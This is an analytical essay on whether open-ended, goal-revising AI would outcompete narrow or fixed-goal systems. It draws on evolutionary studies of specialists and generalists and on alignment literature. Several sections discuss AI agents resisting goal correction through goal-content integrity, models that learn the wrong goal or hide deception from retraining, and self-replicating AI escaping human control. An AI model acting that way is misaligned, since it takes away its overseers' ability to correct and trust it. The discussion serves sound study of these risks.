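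These results are some evidence against the view that unpredictability favours open-ended systems. Dividing money equally among assets and using last week's figure to predict flu visits are about as narrow and fixed as rules can be, and anyone can check them. The flu prediction changes with each week's data, but the rule and its aim stay the same. Both rules also benefited from a stable task, because doctors kept reporting flu visits and someone had already chosen the assets. If a new illness or kind of investment appears, a person has to notice it and add it before the rule can cover it.

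## What evolutionary biology says about specialists and generalists

The simple rules for flu and investment did well partly because the task stayed the same. For living things, the task often changes, such as when they meet a new food, a new disease or a colder climate, and biologists have studied for decades which of them cope. Evolution is also one of Lehman and colleagues' main examples in their case for open-ended AI. Biologists call an organism a specialist if it is fit in one environment and a generalist if it is moderately fit in many. Fitness here roughly means how many surviving offspring an organism leaves.

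### Why some organisms specialise

In the 1960s the American ecologist Richard Levins asked why generalists, which can eat more foods or live on more hosts, have not replaced specialists everywhere, given that almost every environment varies. He concluded that breadth must have a disadvantage. *The problem of mediocre generalists* (Visher and Boots, 2020) reviews what biologists have since learned about this disadvantage, mainly from viruses and other parasites.

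The usual explanation for specialization is a trade-off, in which a gene that helps in one environment does harm in another. Suppose a parasite can infect two equally common hosts. A specialist with a fitness of 10 on one host and 0 on the other totals 10. It outcompetes a generalist with a fitness of 4 on each host, which totals 8, but not one with a fitness of 6 on each, which totals 12. Models of infectious disease also predict that specialists evolve if a generalist is less than half as fit on each host as that host's specialist.

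Generalists can also fall behind specialists without any trade-off. If each generation lives in only one of two environments, natural selection in that generation cannot remove mutations that are harmful only in the other. A generalist population that was once as good as the specialists in both environments would then get worse.

Biologists have had trouble finding trade-offs between fitness in one environment and fitness in another. Visher and Boots report that a virus's fitness on one host may correlate negatively, positively or not at all with its fitness on another. One reason may be that many laboratory organisms still have much room to improve, so they can become fitter in several environments at once. A trade-off appears only as they near their limits. In one experiment with bacteria, generalists adapted as fast as specialists at first but fell behind later. Over much longer periods,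 specialist lineages seem to die out more often than generalist ones, though lineages also tend to specialise in more stable environments.

The answer to Levins's question also depends on what he called the grain of the environment. An environment is fine-grained if an individual experiences all its conditions within one lifetime, as a fox experiences warm days and cold nights. It is coarse-grained if an individual lives in one condition and its offspring live in another, as can happen to insects that breed several times a year.

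In a fine-grained environment, an organism can adjust to each condition it meets, as human skin tans in summer. Biologists call this plasticity. *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against* (2019) reports simulations in which organisms that met ten conditions in a lifetime evolved to match all ten in under 3,000 generations. However, the simulated organisms could change instantly and without any loss of fitness, which real organisms can't.

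If conditions change between generations without warning, a parent can vary its offspring, a strategy called bet-hedging. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* (2022) gives the example of desert plants that keep some of their seeds dormant even when conditions are good. The plants give up some growth that year, but a drought can't kill all their offspring.

### Why the ordinary average misleads

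Suppose a population of specialists doubles in every good year and shrinks to a quarter of its size in every bad one, while a population of generalists grows by 10% every year. If good and bad years are equally likely, the specialists' average yearly multiplier is 1.125, higher than the generalists' 1.1. But a good year and a bad year together multiply the specialists by $2\times0.25=0.5$, so they tend to halve every two years.

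Over $T$ years, of which a share $p$ are good, a population that multiplies by $a$ in good years and $b$ in bad ones grows by a factor of $a^{pT}b^{(1-p)T}$. This equals $G^T$, where

$$G=a^{p}\,b^{1-p}$$

is the geometric mean of the yearly factors. For the specialists it is $\sqrt{2\times0.25}\approx0.71$. Autzen and Okasha (2022), in *On geometric mean fitness*, trace the use of this measure to work by Lewontin and Cohen and by Gillespie on natural selection in fluctuating environments. In the simplest version the population is large and asexual, its generations don't overlap, and crowding doesn't limit its growth.

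| Strategy | Good year | Bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | 1,000 organisms after 10 good and 10 bad years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good-year specialist | 2 | 0.25 | 1.125 | 0.71 | About 1 |
| Generalist | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | About 6,700 |
| Equal mix of good-year and bad-year specialists | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 | About 10,500 |

The arithmetic mean still correctly gives the average across all possible runs of 20 years, in which 1,000 specialists would become about 10,500, more than the 6,700 generalists. But a few very lucky runs account for most of that figure. The specialists finish ahead only if at least 15 of the 20 years are good, which has about a 2% chance if good and bad years are equally likely. In the long run, specialists outgrow the generalists only if $2^p\times0.25^{1-p}>1.1$, where $p$ is the share of good years, so more than about 71% of years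 must be good.

A lineage made up only of specialists can also outgrow the generalists. Suppose a second kind of specialist doubles in bad years and shrinks to a quarter in good ones. If every parent has equal numbers of both kinds of offspring, the lineage multiplies by 1.125 every year. *Evolving generalists in switching rugged landscapes* (2019) summarises earlier theory, according to which switching between specialist forms works better when the environment changes slowly enough, and a single generalist form works better when change is rapid, for example faster than a cell divides.

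The best mix can be uneven. *Geometric-Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long-Term Survival Probability* (Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito, 2025) revisits a model in which parents divide their offspring between two habitats. A population in the risky habitat multiplies by 1.2 in two-thirds of years and by 0.7 in the rest, while one in the safe but poor habitat always multiplies by 0.98. Putting all the offspring in the risky habitat gives the highest arithmetic mean growth rate, but putting about 85% there gives the highest geometric mean.

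Okabe and colleagues' main finding is a limit on this approach. They simulated populations of 100 organisms whose geometric mean growth rate was always 0.95, so all of them would eventually die out. Populations with more variable growth were more likely to be alive after 100 generations, presumably because a lucky run can delay extinction. In the two-habitat model, the mix with the best chance of survival depended on how many generations they simulated, so a strategy that is best in the long run may be a poor choice over a shorter period.

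### How fast the environment must change

*Evolution in a changing environment* (Baronchelli, Chater and colleagues, 2013) calculates how fast the environment must change for generalists to take over. Its model population has a fixed size and contains specialists, generalists and misfits, with fitnesses $f_S>f_N>f_M$. At each step, either an organism reproduces and its offspring replaces another organism chosen at random, or the environment changes, which can turn a specialist into a misfit but doesn't affect generalists. A fraction $m$ of offspring are mutants, all of them misfits.

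Let $\ell$ be the rate of environmental change relative to the ordinary death rate. At $\ell=1$, a specialist is as likely to become a misfit through environmental change as it is to die. In the simplest case, misfits never recover. The shares of specialists ($\rho_S$) and generalists ($\rho_N$) then change at the rates

$$\dot\rho_S=\rho_S\left[(1-m)\frac{f_S}{\phi}-1-\ell\right],\qquad \dot\rho_N=\rho_N\left[(1-m)\frac{f_N}{\phi}-1\right],$$

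where $\phi$ is the average fitness of the population. In each bracket, the first term is births of the parent's own type and the 1 is deaths. The specialists have an extra loss, $\ell$, from environmental change.

Suppose the population has no generalists yet and the share of specialists has settled down. Their bracket must then be zero, which gives $\phi=(1-m)f_S/(1+\ell)$. Now a few generalists arrive. They spread if their own bracket is positive, or in other words if $(1-m)f_N>\phi$. Substituting for $\phi$ cancels the mutation term and leaves $1+\ell>f_S/f_N$, or

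$$\ell>\frac{f_S-f_N}{f_N}.$$

The right-hand side is the specialist's relative advantage. If specialists are twice as fit as generalists ($f_S=2$, $f_N=1$), generalists win once $\ell$ exceeds 1. The threshold is 0.1 if specialists are 10% fitter, and 4 if they are five times as fit. Mutation must also be low enough that $m<1-f_M/f_N$, or misfits take over entirely. If misfits have a fitness of 0.5, that limit is 50%.

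The switch is abrupt. With fitnesses of 2, 1 and 0.5 and a mutation rate of 5%, a population just below the threshold has about 30% specialists and 70% misfits. Just above it, the population has 90% generalists and 10% misfits. Average fitness is about 0.95 on both sides, so it can't be used to predict the switch.

Baronchelli and colleagues use the model to explain why genes adapted to some features of human culture and not others. Dairy farming lasted long enough for the ability to digest milk to spread. A particular language changes too fast for genes to adapt to it, so the researchers expect people to be born able to learn any language.

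The model favours generalists in one respect, because some are present from the start. Its population size is also fixed, so the population can't die out. Each change affects at most one specialist, whereas a drought harms all of them at once. If shocks affect the whole population together, geometric mean fitness also matters.

### When change is too fast or too slow

*Tuning environmental timescales to evolve and maintain generalists* (Sachdeva, Husain and colleagues, 2019) examines how generalists could evolve in a population of only specialists, using the immune system as an example. During an infection, the cells that make antibodies mutate and compete, and those whose antibodies bind best to the virus multiply. HIV has many strains, so a good vaccine would lead these cells to evolve antibodies that bind most of them. Such antibodies are generalists, and specialists often outcompete them.

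Sachdeva and colleagues simulated about 500 antibodies that faced two viral strains in turn. All started as the same specialist, which could bind the first strain but not the second. Antibodies that bound the current strain tended to multiply, and the others tended to die. A generalist had to bind both strains, largely by recognising a part that the strains share.

Generalists evolved reliably only when the strains alternated at an intermediate pace. When the strains alternated quickly, the population usually died out before the right mutations appeared. When they alternated slowly, generalists evolved but then disappeared, even though they were about as fit as the specialists. Far more possible antibodies bind one strain than bind both, so during a long spell with one strain, random mutations turned generalists back into specialists. At an intermediate pace, generalists had time to evolve,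 but the strain changed before they disappeared.

A second set of simulations gave the same result for a different reason. Here an antibody could become a generalist only by passing through intermediate forms that bound poorly. Fast switching had the same effect as a constant environment that averaged the two strains, and the population stayed near its starting point. With slower switching, specialists had to keep evolving towards whichever strain was present, which sometimes led them to a generalist form. Switching hardly disturbed the generalists, so they accumulated. Even slower switching wasted time and eventually let generalists turn back into specialists.

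In the first model, gradually speeding up the changes worked better than any constant pace. Each period lasted five-sixths as long as the one before. The slow start gave generalists time to evolve, and the later fast switching removed specialists. Sachdeva and colleagues also built a simulation from antibodies found in an HIV patient. Alternating two strains of the virus produced generalists, but presenting both at once did not. Alternation worked less well when the researchers shuffled the data so that the specialists for the two strains were more alike.

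These results make the slogan that a changing world favours generalists hard to apply without numbers, because the outcome depends on how fast the environment changes relative to how fast the population can adapt. If the population is small and there are very many possible forms, generalists may take longer to evolve than to disappear, and there may then be no constant pace of change that favours them.

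### Evolution in the laboratory

Microbes and small animals breed fast enough for biologists to test these ideas directly. In the largest experiment covered here, Fasanello, Liu and colleagues grew 448 lineages of brewer's yeast for 50 days, or about 500 generations (*Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach adaptive outcomes*, 2023). Some lineages lived with a constant level of salt or copper, while for others the level alternated every day, for example between none and 80% of the lethal dose.

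To measure how much breadth reduced fitness gains, Fasanello and colleagues plotted each lineage's gain in fitness without the chemical against its gain at the 80% dose. They drew a line between the average for yeast that had evolved with no chemical and the average for yeast that had evolved at a constant 80%. If a lineage from the alternating treatments fell below this line, breadth had reduced its fitness gains, whereas a lineage on the line had gained breadth without any such reduction.

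In salt, 55% of these lineages were clearly below the line, 29% were close to it and 16% were clearly above it. In copper, the figures were 52%, 39% and 9%. (The article prints 82% for the first copper figure, but its count is 46 out of 88.) Generalists were usually at a disadvantage, but some lineages avoided it, and a few outdid specialists in the specialists' own environment. The disadvantage may also have been temporary, since the lineages in alternating conditions may have adapted more slowly.

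*Adaptation costs to constant and alternating polluted environments* (Dutilleul, Réale and colleagues, 2017) found no extra cost to nematode worms of adapting to alternating pollutants. The researchers switched some populations between uranium and salt every generation for 22 generations. In both pollutants, these worms did as well as, or better than, worms that had lived with only one of them.

Whether the change is predictable may matter too. Lambros, Pechuan-Jorge and colleagues grew 24 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* for about 600 generations at temperatures that switched between 15°C and 43°C (*Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment*, 2021). The switches were regular for 16 populations and random for the other eight. They counted a strain as a generalist if it grew faster than its ancestor at both temperatures. Generalists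 were more common under regular switching, though the evidence was borderline ($p=0.054$).

This fits poorly with the idea that unpredictability favours breadth, but the experiment doesn't isolate unpredictability. Under the regular pattern, the temperature changed only when the bacteria had grown to a certain density, so a population had to grow at both temperatures to get through the cycle. Under the random pattern, it only had to survive the worse temperature until the next switch. Two strains from the slower regular pattern also seem to have adapted to the cycle itself. At 15°C, they grew at least as well as their ancestors if they had just been at 43°C, but worse than their ancestors if they had already been at 15°C.

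The clearest failure involved the wheat curl mite, a crop pest. Laska, Magalhães and colleagues (2021), in *A sink host allows a specialist herbivore to persist*, moved 30 populations between wheat and smooth brome, a wild grass, every three generations. Each population began with about 300 mites from a genetically varied stock. None adapted to brome. Half were extinct by about the eighth generation, and all 30 within 22 generations. Populations that lived only on brome died out even sooner, while all ten that lived only on wheat survived.

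The same research group got the opposite result with a different second plant. Skoracka, Laska and colleagues (2022), in *Effective specialist or jack of all trades*, alternated mites of the same genetic type between wheat and barley, again every three generations. After 45 generations, these mites did much better on barley than their ancestors had, and no worse on wheat. But after 60 generations, they left about 42% fewer descendants in two weeks on wheat than wheat specialists did, and about 24% fewer on barley than barley specialists.

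The generalist mites also did better on plants their lineages had not encountered during the experiment. In two weeks, they left about 40% more descendants than the wheat specialists on rye and about 24 times as many on brome. Two weeks is only about two generations, so the brome result doesn't mean they could have lived there permanently. In Laska and colleagues' experiment, mite numbers on brome held steady for two or three generations and then declined.

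The pace of change was the same in both mite experiments, so the outcomes probably differed because the second plants differed in quality. Barley was poor enough to favour adaptation but good enough for the mites to survive while they adapted. On brome, they did not have enough time to adapt.

### What carries over to AI

The geometric mean applies when this year's result determines how much is at stake next year. This is roughly true of a start-up that puts all its revenue back into one product, because one terrible year can wipe out the gains of several good ones. The geometric mean does not apply to a government department that spends £100 million every year regardless of the previous year's result. With the returns in the example above, specialists would bring the department an average of £112.5 million a year and generalists £110 million. These returns add up over the years rather than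 multiply, so the department should choose the specialists.

Unlike biological specialists, narrow AI systems can also be retrained on new examples or replaced with other narrow systems when they stop working well. Suppose this raises the specialist's factor in bad years from 0.25 to 0.8. If good and bad years are equally likely, its geometric mean becomes $\sqrt{2\times0.8}\approx1.26$, which beats the generalist's 1.1. Any bad-year factor above about 0.61 would also beat the generalist. With a factor of 0.8, the specialist wins in the long run if more than about 35% of years are good, compared with 71% when the factor is 0.25.

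The fuller version of Baronchelli and colleagues' model has something similar. When the environment changes, a misfit may turn out to suit the new conditions, and a parameter $p$ sets how readily this happens. With the fitnesses 2, 1 and 0.5 and almost no mutation, generalists win only if

$$\ell>\frac{1}{1-2p}.$$

The threshold is 1 if misfits never recover, 2 if $p=0.25$ and 5 if $p=0.4$. If $p$ is 0.5 or more, specialists survive at any pace of change. Baronchelli and colleagues focus on small values of $p$, because in nature a misfit recovers only by luck. Developers retrain a system on purpose, so the equivalent of $p$ for AI could be much higher.

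Retraining requires somebody to notice the failure and find data on the new conditions, and conditions may change again before the work is finished. The strength of the retraining objection therefore depends on how quickly and cheaply AI can be retrained, which experiments on mites or yeast cannot measure.

AI developers can also hedge their bets with less sacrifice than a plant can. A company can store an old specialised model for almost nothing and bring it back if the old conditions return, much as a desert plant keeps dormant seeds. It can also run several narrow systems that fail in different circumstances, like the mix of two specialists that beat the generalists. These hedges protect the company only against conditions that at least one of its systems can handle.

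Where generalists win, their success is evidence for breadth, not open-endedness. A generalist organism corresponds to a general-purpose AI system, which may or may not be open-ended. In Baronchelli and colleagues' model, generalists win because they stay the same while the environment changes. Skoracka and colleagues use the phrase "open-ended phenotypes" to mean organisms that can tolerate a wide range of environments, not ones that keep producing anything new. The mites succeeded on rye, but rye is a close relative of wheat and barley. None of these studies tests whether revising one's goals is beneficial.

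The better biological parallel for an open-ended system is a whole evolving population, which keeps producing new forms. Those forms include specialists as well as generalists, so evolution's success doesn't show that each form it produces should be a generalist. Baronchelli and colleagues' model can't show an advantage for open-endedness either, because it treats every mutation as harmful. Sachdeva and colleagues' simulations do allow useful mutations, and a population of specialists needs them to produce generalists. But new variants have to appear in time to save the population. The mites on brome came from a stock that Laska and colleagues had made unusually diverse, and they had up to 22 generations to adapt, but every population died out.

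## Whether competition favours fixed goals or goals that change

There is no biological test of whether revising goals helps, so the argument that it does is mostly philosophical. Weinbaum (who also writes as Weaver) and Goertzel make this argument.

### The argument for revising goals

The argument starts from Weinbaum's remark that competence and goals co-evolve. Goertzel, in *Open-Ended Motivations*, adds that an open-ended intelligence pursues two aims at once. One is individuation, which here means surviving as a distinct individual in uncertain conditions with limited resources. The other is self-transcendence, which means growing into something that its earlier self could not have understood. He expects the coming decades to be so uncertain that more open-ended systems will have "a significant evolutionary advantage". He does not spell out the steps, but they seem to be these:

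1. A system's goals and abilities develop together, so a system that cannot revise its goals will also stop gaining some kinds of ability.
2. The world keeps changing in ways nobody foresaw, and some changes make an existing goal pointless, or harmful to the system that pursues it.
3. A system that revises its goals can drop such a goal, but a system with a fixed goal has to go on pursuing it.
4. Systems that stop gaining abilities or go on pursuing pointless goals are less likely to survive and be copied.
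5. Therefore, in such a world, systems that revise their goals will outlast systems that do not.

In support of the first premise, Goertzel compared AI to a growing child, who gets better at achieving things and also becomes interested in different ones. In 2025, after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, he wrote *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. He grants there that a very intelligent mind could in theory have a very stupid goal, but argues that in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. He says that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and also tend to be more compassionate, and that developers can influence the behaviour of language models through training.

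Neither example gives the premise much support. Mammals also nurse their young, which may explain their compassion better than intelligence does. If developers can train a model towards one set of values, they can presumably train an equally able model towards another. Weinbaum conceded that people could force intelligent agents to follow rigid goals, but he objected that this would resemble slavery and end badly.

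Goertzel describes individuation and self-transcendence together as the core goal of every open-ended intelligence. He regards this goal as self-contradictory because a system that changes radically may no longer be the same individual, so the goal isn't an ordinary utility function. But a system that always aims to survive and grow is keeping that aim fixed. If it outlasts a paperclip maker, one reason may be that survival was its goal and not the paperclip maker's.

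### Why an agent would protect its goal

Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their argument depends on the difference between a final goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, which it pursues only as a means to something else.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. Goertzel objects that many things are possible in principle but fantastically unlikely. This is a fair objection to anyone who uses the thesis to predict what goals AI will have, because the thesis contains no probabilities. But to support the first premise, Goertzel would need to show that a fixed goal limits an agent's abilities.

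The second idea is goal-content integrity, the tendency of an agent to protect its final goal from change. Let $V_g(h)$ be how well an agent with goal $g$ expects that goal to fare if its future self pursues goal $h$. Then

$$V_g(g)\ge V_g(h)\quad\text{for every other goal } h,$$

because a future self that pursues $g$ will choose whatever it expects to be best for $g$. For example, an agent that wants paperclips expects fewer of them if it later comes to want staples. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives" unless something explicitly counteracted them, and he counted protecting their goals among these.

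The inequality assumes that the future self would be equally capable with either goal, and that the goal affects only the future self's choices. The second assumption fails if others react to the goal. For example, an agent may gain by giving up a goal that makes it easy to blackmail, provided the blackmailers can tell that it has done so.

Omohundro also expected self-improving systems to make their goals more definite. In a talk, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), he imagined a chess-playing system whose designers also want it to play checkers. The system has to decide which game to play and how to weigh the two, and it can record the answer in a utility function. If he is right, a system may revise its goals for a while and then settle on fixed ones.

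However, an agent can have good reason to keep its goal and still lose the competition. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips can build either a successor that shares its goal and has a 60% chance of beating all rivals, or one with an unrelated goal and a 90% chance. The second would make no paperclips, so the AI is right, given its goal, to build the first. But a rival that doesn't care what its successors want will build the stronger one. Goertzel's early argument about AI systems that write their own successors deals with this kind of case.

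The example works only if an agent must give up some ability to keep its goal. According to the orthogonality thesis, an equally able successor with the original goal is possible, but the agent may not know how to build one or how to check its goal. Goertzel agrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that a human-level AI that can freely modify itself will probably end up with different goals. If so, few final goals may stay fixed through repeated redesign, even if the agents aim to keep them.

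### A paperclip maker whose market vanishes

Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of a paperclip factory, and then offices stop using paper. If the agent's final goal is the owner's profit, paperclips were only a means to it, so the agent can retool the factory to make surgical clips without changing its goal.

An agent whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can also switch to surgical clips when nobody wants paperclips any more. Its goal hasn't changed, so it can spend the profits from surgical clips on making paperclips it can't sell. This spending puts it at a disadvantage. If the agent and a rival both earn 10% a year on their capital, but the agent spends 2% of its capital each year on paperclips, the rival grows about 17-fold in 30 years and the agent only about 10-fold. A patient agent would avoid this by reinvesting everything for 30 years and making its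 paperclips at the end. Until then, it would behave just like an agent that wanted profit, so competition would favour patience here without removing the paperclip goal.

A narrow system, such as a controller that bends wire whenever an order arrives, is the most likely to fail because it can do nothing else.

An agent that revises its final goal might switch to making surgical clips, but it might also switch to composing chess problems, which would not cover the factory's costs. Revision helps only if something steers the agent towards goals that keep it going. If it tests each new goal by whether it makes money, making money is in effect its final goal. If it has no such test, the owner needs many agents that try different goals, and has to accept that most will fail. This is Lehman and colleagues' "diversify-and-filter" approach, which is of little use to a single factory.

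The third premise is therefore false for capable agents with many final goals, because they can change all their means. It is more plausible when the goal itself was a mistake. Goertzel complains that an agent with a permanent utility function cannot discover that it formed its goals on a poor understanding of the world. Suppose a postal company tells an agent to maximise the number of letters it delivers, but customers really want to keep in touch. Once customers have email, the agent might fill their letterboxes with junk mail. The company would want to correct the goal, but goal-content integrity gives the agent a reason to resist.

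A company that foresees this problem can buy a system whose goals people can change, rather than one that revises its own goals. An assistant that takes new instructions every morning still has the fixed goal of doing what its user asks. When the world changes, the users notice and ask for something else. This provides much of the adaptability that Goertzel wants without letting the system decide its own purpose.

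### Why varied environments may favour search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) presents a separate argument that varied environments make AI systems more goal-directed on the inside. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because it doesn't search. Training is an optimiser because it searches for good network weights. Hubinger and colleagues ask when training will produce a network that is itself an optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser.

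Their toy model has an environment with $N$ versions, each of which requires completely different behaviour. Training has an amount $P$ of optimisation to spend, measured by how often it can halve the range of possible behaviours. Producing a network that can do an amount $x$ of search for itself costs $f(x)$. Training spends the rest on ready-made responses, which it has to divide among all $N$ versions. The network can apply its own search in full to whichever version it meets. The total for each version is therefore

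$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x,$$

and training chooses the $x$ that makes this largest.

Suppose $P=100$ and $f(x)=x^2$. With two versions, the best $x$ is 1 and the total is 50.5, hardly more than the 50 available without search. With 20 versions, the best $x$ is 10, which uses the entire budget and gives a total of 10, twice what ready-made responses alone would give. This fits the fact that simple rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, while the best programs for chess and Go have long searched explicitly through possible moves.

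Search can have an advantage even in an environment that doesn't vary. A list of every turn in one long maze may take up more space than a general method for solving mazes. Training that favours compact solutions may therefore produce the general method, even if it only ever uses that one maze.

Hubinger and colleagues call the model a sketch with many questionable simplifications. Training may fail to find a search algorithm even where one would help, because it improves a network gradually and a partly built one may be useless. A penalty on computing time also favours ready-made responses. When they wrote, developers used vastly more computation to train a model than to run it. Companies have since trained language models to reason at length before they answer, which moves some of that computation from training to use. Such reasoning is not necessarily a search for ways to meet a stored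 objective.

This argument counts against the idea that varied environments favour systems without goals. It doesn't show that such environments favour fixed goals, because a system can search just as well for ways to achieve a goal it later revises. It also doesn't show that the learned goal will be the right one. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if every door in the training mazes is red, an agent may learn to seek red things instead of doors. A change in the environment can therefore both reward an agent's ability to search and reveal that it learned the wrong goal.

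### What an agent with many goals has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about what such agents must have learned. The agent receives a goal made up of steps and chooses actions to achieve it. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current one. Each action leads from the current state to each possible next state with a probability that never changes. A world model is an estimate of these probabilities.

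The proof infers the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often a robot succeeds when it tries to open a valve. The robot's goal is either to press a red button and then succeed in at most $k$ of its next $n$ attempts, or to press a blue button and then succeed in more than $k$. If the robot is good at achieving such goals, the button it presses shows which result is more likely. The experimenter raises $k$ until the robot switches from blue to red. If it switches when $k$ is about 30 and $n$ is 100, the valve opens on about 30% of attempts.

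Suppose the agent's chance of achieving any goal of up to $n$ steps is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Then the estimate $\hat P$ of a true probability $P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P=0.3$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 7 percentage points for goals of 101 steps and about 2 points for goals of 1,001 steps. So an agent that can handle long goals must have learned a good deal about its world, even if nobody built a world model into it. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the extracted model still became more accurate as they learned to handle longer goals.

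The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action, and Richens and colleagues proved that such agents need no world model. For other agents, the theorem shows that the information is present in their behaviour, but it does not show that they use it to plan.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent cannot fully see. For agents that don't act at random, he also showed that choices between just two sequences of steps are enough. His result for partly hidden environments assumes that the agent has unlimited time. In that proof, the agent can do as well as possible by wandering at random after its first move, so only that move reflects what it knows. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail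 if slowness were penalised.

Both theorems assume that the rules of the environment stay the same. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) comes closer to describing a changing world. It proves that to do well under a large enough set of changes to its environment, an agent must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. Knowing that two things usually occur together is not enough, because a change may separate them.

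These results support part of the orthogonality thesis. The agent in the 2025 theorem can take on any goal in a large class, and one world model contains the knowledge it needs for all of them. Within that class, its competence does not depend on which goal it has. Weinbaum could reply that the theorem takes the possible states and goals as given, whereas his theory of open-ended intelligence is about how they come to exist.

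The theorem also implies, as Richens and colleagues point out, that nobody can guarantee an agent will succeed at long tasks in a domain it can't learn to model well. Such an agent will have to keep learning as it acts. A system that revises its goals has the same problem, since it needs some idea of what will happen in order to choose a better goal.

### Breeding and natural selection

The effect of competition on goals also depends on who or what does the selecting. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will evolve to be selfish. Boudry and Friederich summarise his argument in *The Selfish Machine?*. He reasons that a competitive market for AI meets the basic conditions for natural selection, because companies keep and copy features of the systems that do best, and that natural selection usually produces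 selfish creatures. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when it helps relatives or when others return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that these circumstances will hold for AI systems far more capable than people.

If he is right, the content of a goal matters more than whether it is fixed. A lineage with a permanent goal of copying itself would outnumber one that kept revising its goals and stopped trying to copy itself.

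Boudry and Friederich reply that meeting the basic conditions is not enough to produce selfishness. If a breeder keeps only the gentlest puppy from each litter, the competition is ruthless but the dogs become gentle. They argue that people are similarly domesticating AI by choosing helpful and obedient systems. AI development also differs from natural selection in the wild because engineers make large, planned changes and companies borrow improvements from one another.

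Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, whose backgrounds are in biology and AI, find this comparison too reassuring. Their first objection is that farmers breed animals for traits such as milk yield, which have little to do with how easy the animals are to control, while developers select AI for intelligence, which may help it escape control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that chess computers became far better than any human at chess and are no harder to control. This is weak evidence, because a chess computer can only make chess moves.

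They also object that many people can copy and modify openly released models, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry replies that thousands of people with different tastes also bred dogs, without a central plan. This answers the objection fairly well, since humans still do the selecting. But they can select for harmful traits, and Boudry accepts that some will.

The objection about deception is harder to answer, because breeders can select only for what they can observe. Boudry doubts that current models are really deceptive, and adds that companies train out such behaviour when they notice it, which makes a model that shows it less likely to survive. That is true of the deception they notice, but if they miss some, retraining could favour the models that hide it best. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly argue that imperfect attempts to remove AI that copies itself in the wild would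 favour the versions hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

All of these writers agree that AI systems that reproduce without human control would be dangerous. Tierra, a closed simulation in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is a small-scale precedent. Parasites evolved in it without anyone selecting for them. Boudry thinks such systems will probably be released into the wild at some point, but he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, not a catastrophe.

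A system might also seek power without being selected for selfishness, because power is useful for most goals. Svarc replies in *Defending Alignment* that this leaves open how much power it would seek. A father needs some resources to care for his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always pursue more. Svarc adds that if economic incentives shape what AI cares about, they should even more strongly discourage a desire to destroy humanity.

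As long as people choose between AI systems, they have little reason to favour one that resists their attempts to change its goal or one that changes its goal without asking. Most users would presumably prefer a system whose goal they can set and correct.

### Bounded services or agents

People can also choose to buy less goal-directed systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that a collection of AI services could do everything people want, each carrying out a limited task within limited time and resources. One service might translate a contract and another might design a circuit. AI can also do the work of developing new services, so if the paperclip market vanishes, the collection can produce a service for designing surgical clips. The collection keeps changing without any system in it needing a long-term goal of its own. Hubinger and colleagues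 suggest the same approach as a way to avoid learned optimisers, since training on narrower tasks is less likely to produce them.

The essayist Gwern Branwen had already made the opposing case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). His economic argument is that in a fast business such as trading, a firm that lets its AI act directly will beat one whose AI only gives advice, because advice has to wait for a person to act on it. He also argues that agents make better tools, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think will learn more than one that passively processes what it receives.

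Drexler's best reply is that none of this requires an unlimited goal. Choosing experiments is also a task, and a company can give a system a budget, a deadline and the power to act, then end the job. The trading firm needs a fast agent, but the agent's goals don't have to extend past the market's close.

Gwern's best reply is that someone has to decide which services to run and how to combine their results. If people do this, they slow everything down. A company under pressure will hand the job to an AI system and extend the system's deadlines and budget whenever that is profitable, until it has something close to a long-term agent. The strength of this reply depends on how much speed companies gain by removing these limits and how much they lose when an agent with fewer limits makes a mistake.

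## Experiments on discovery with and without a fixed objective

The case for goals that change rests mostly on argument, but researchers have tested a related claim about search. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who helped create POET, argue that aiming at an ambitious target is often a poor way to reach it. If they are right, a search that looks only for new things should sometimes find what a search with a fixed objective misses.

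### Why an objective can mislead

Many search methods score each candidate by how close it comes to a goal, then make variations on the highest scorers. This works well if every useful step raises the score. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that many useful steps toward an ambitious goal, which they call stepping stones, don't raise the score because they may look nothing like the goal. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when one pulls the fingers apart. To escape, one must first push them together, which seems like the wrong direction.

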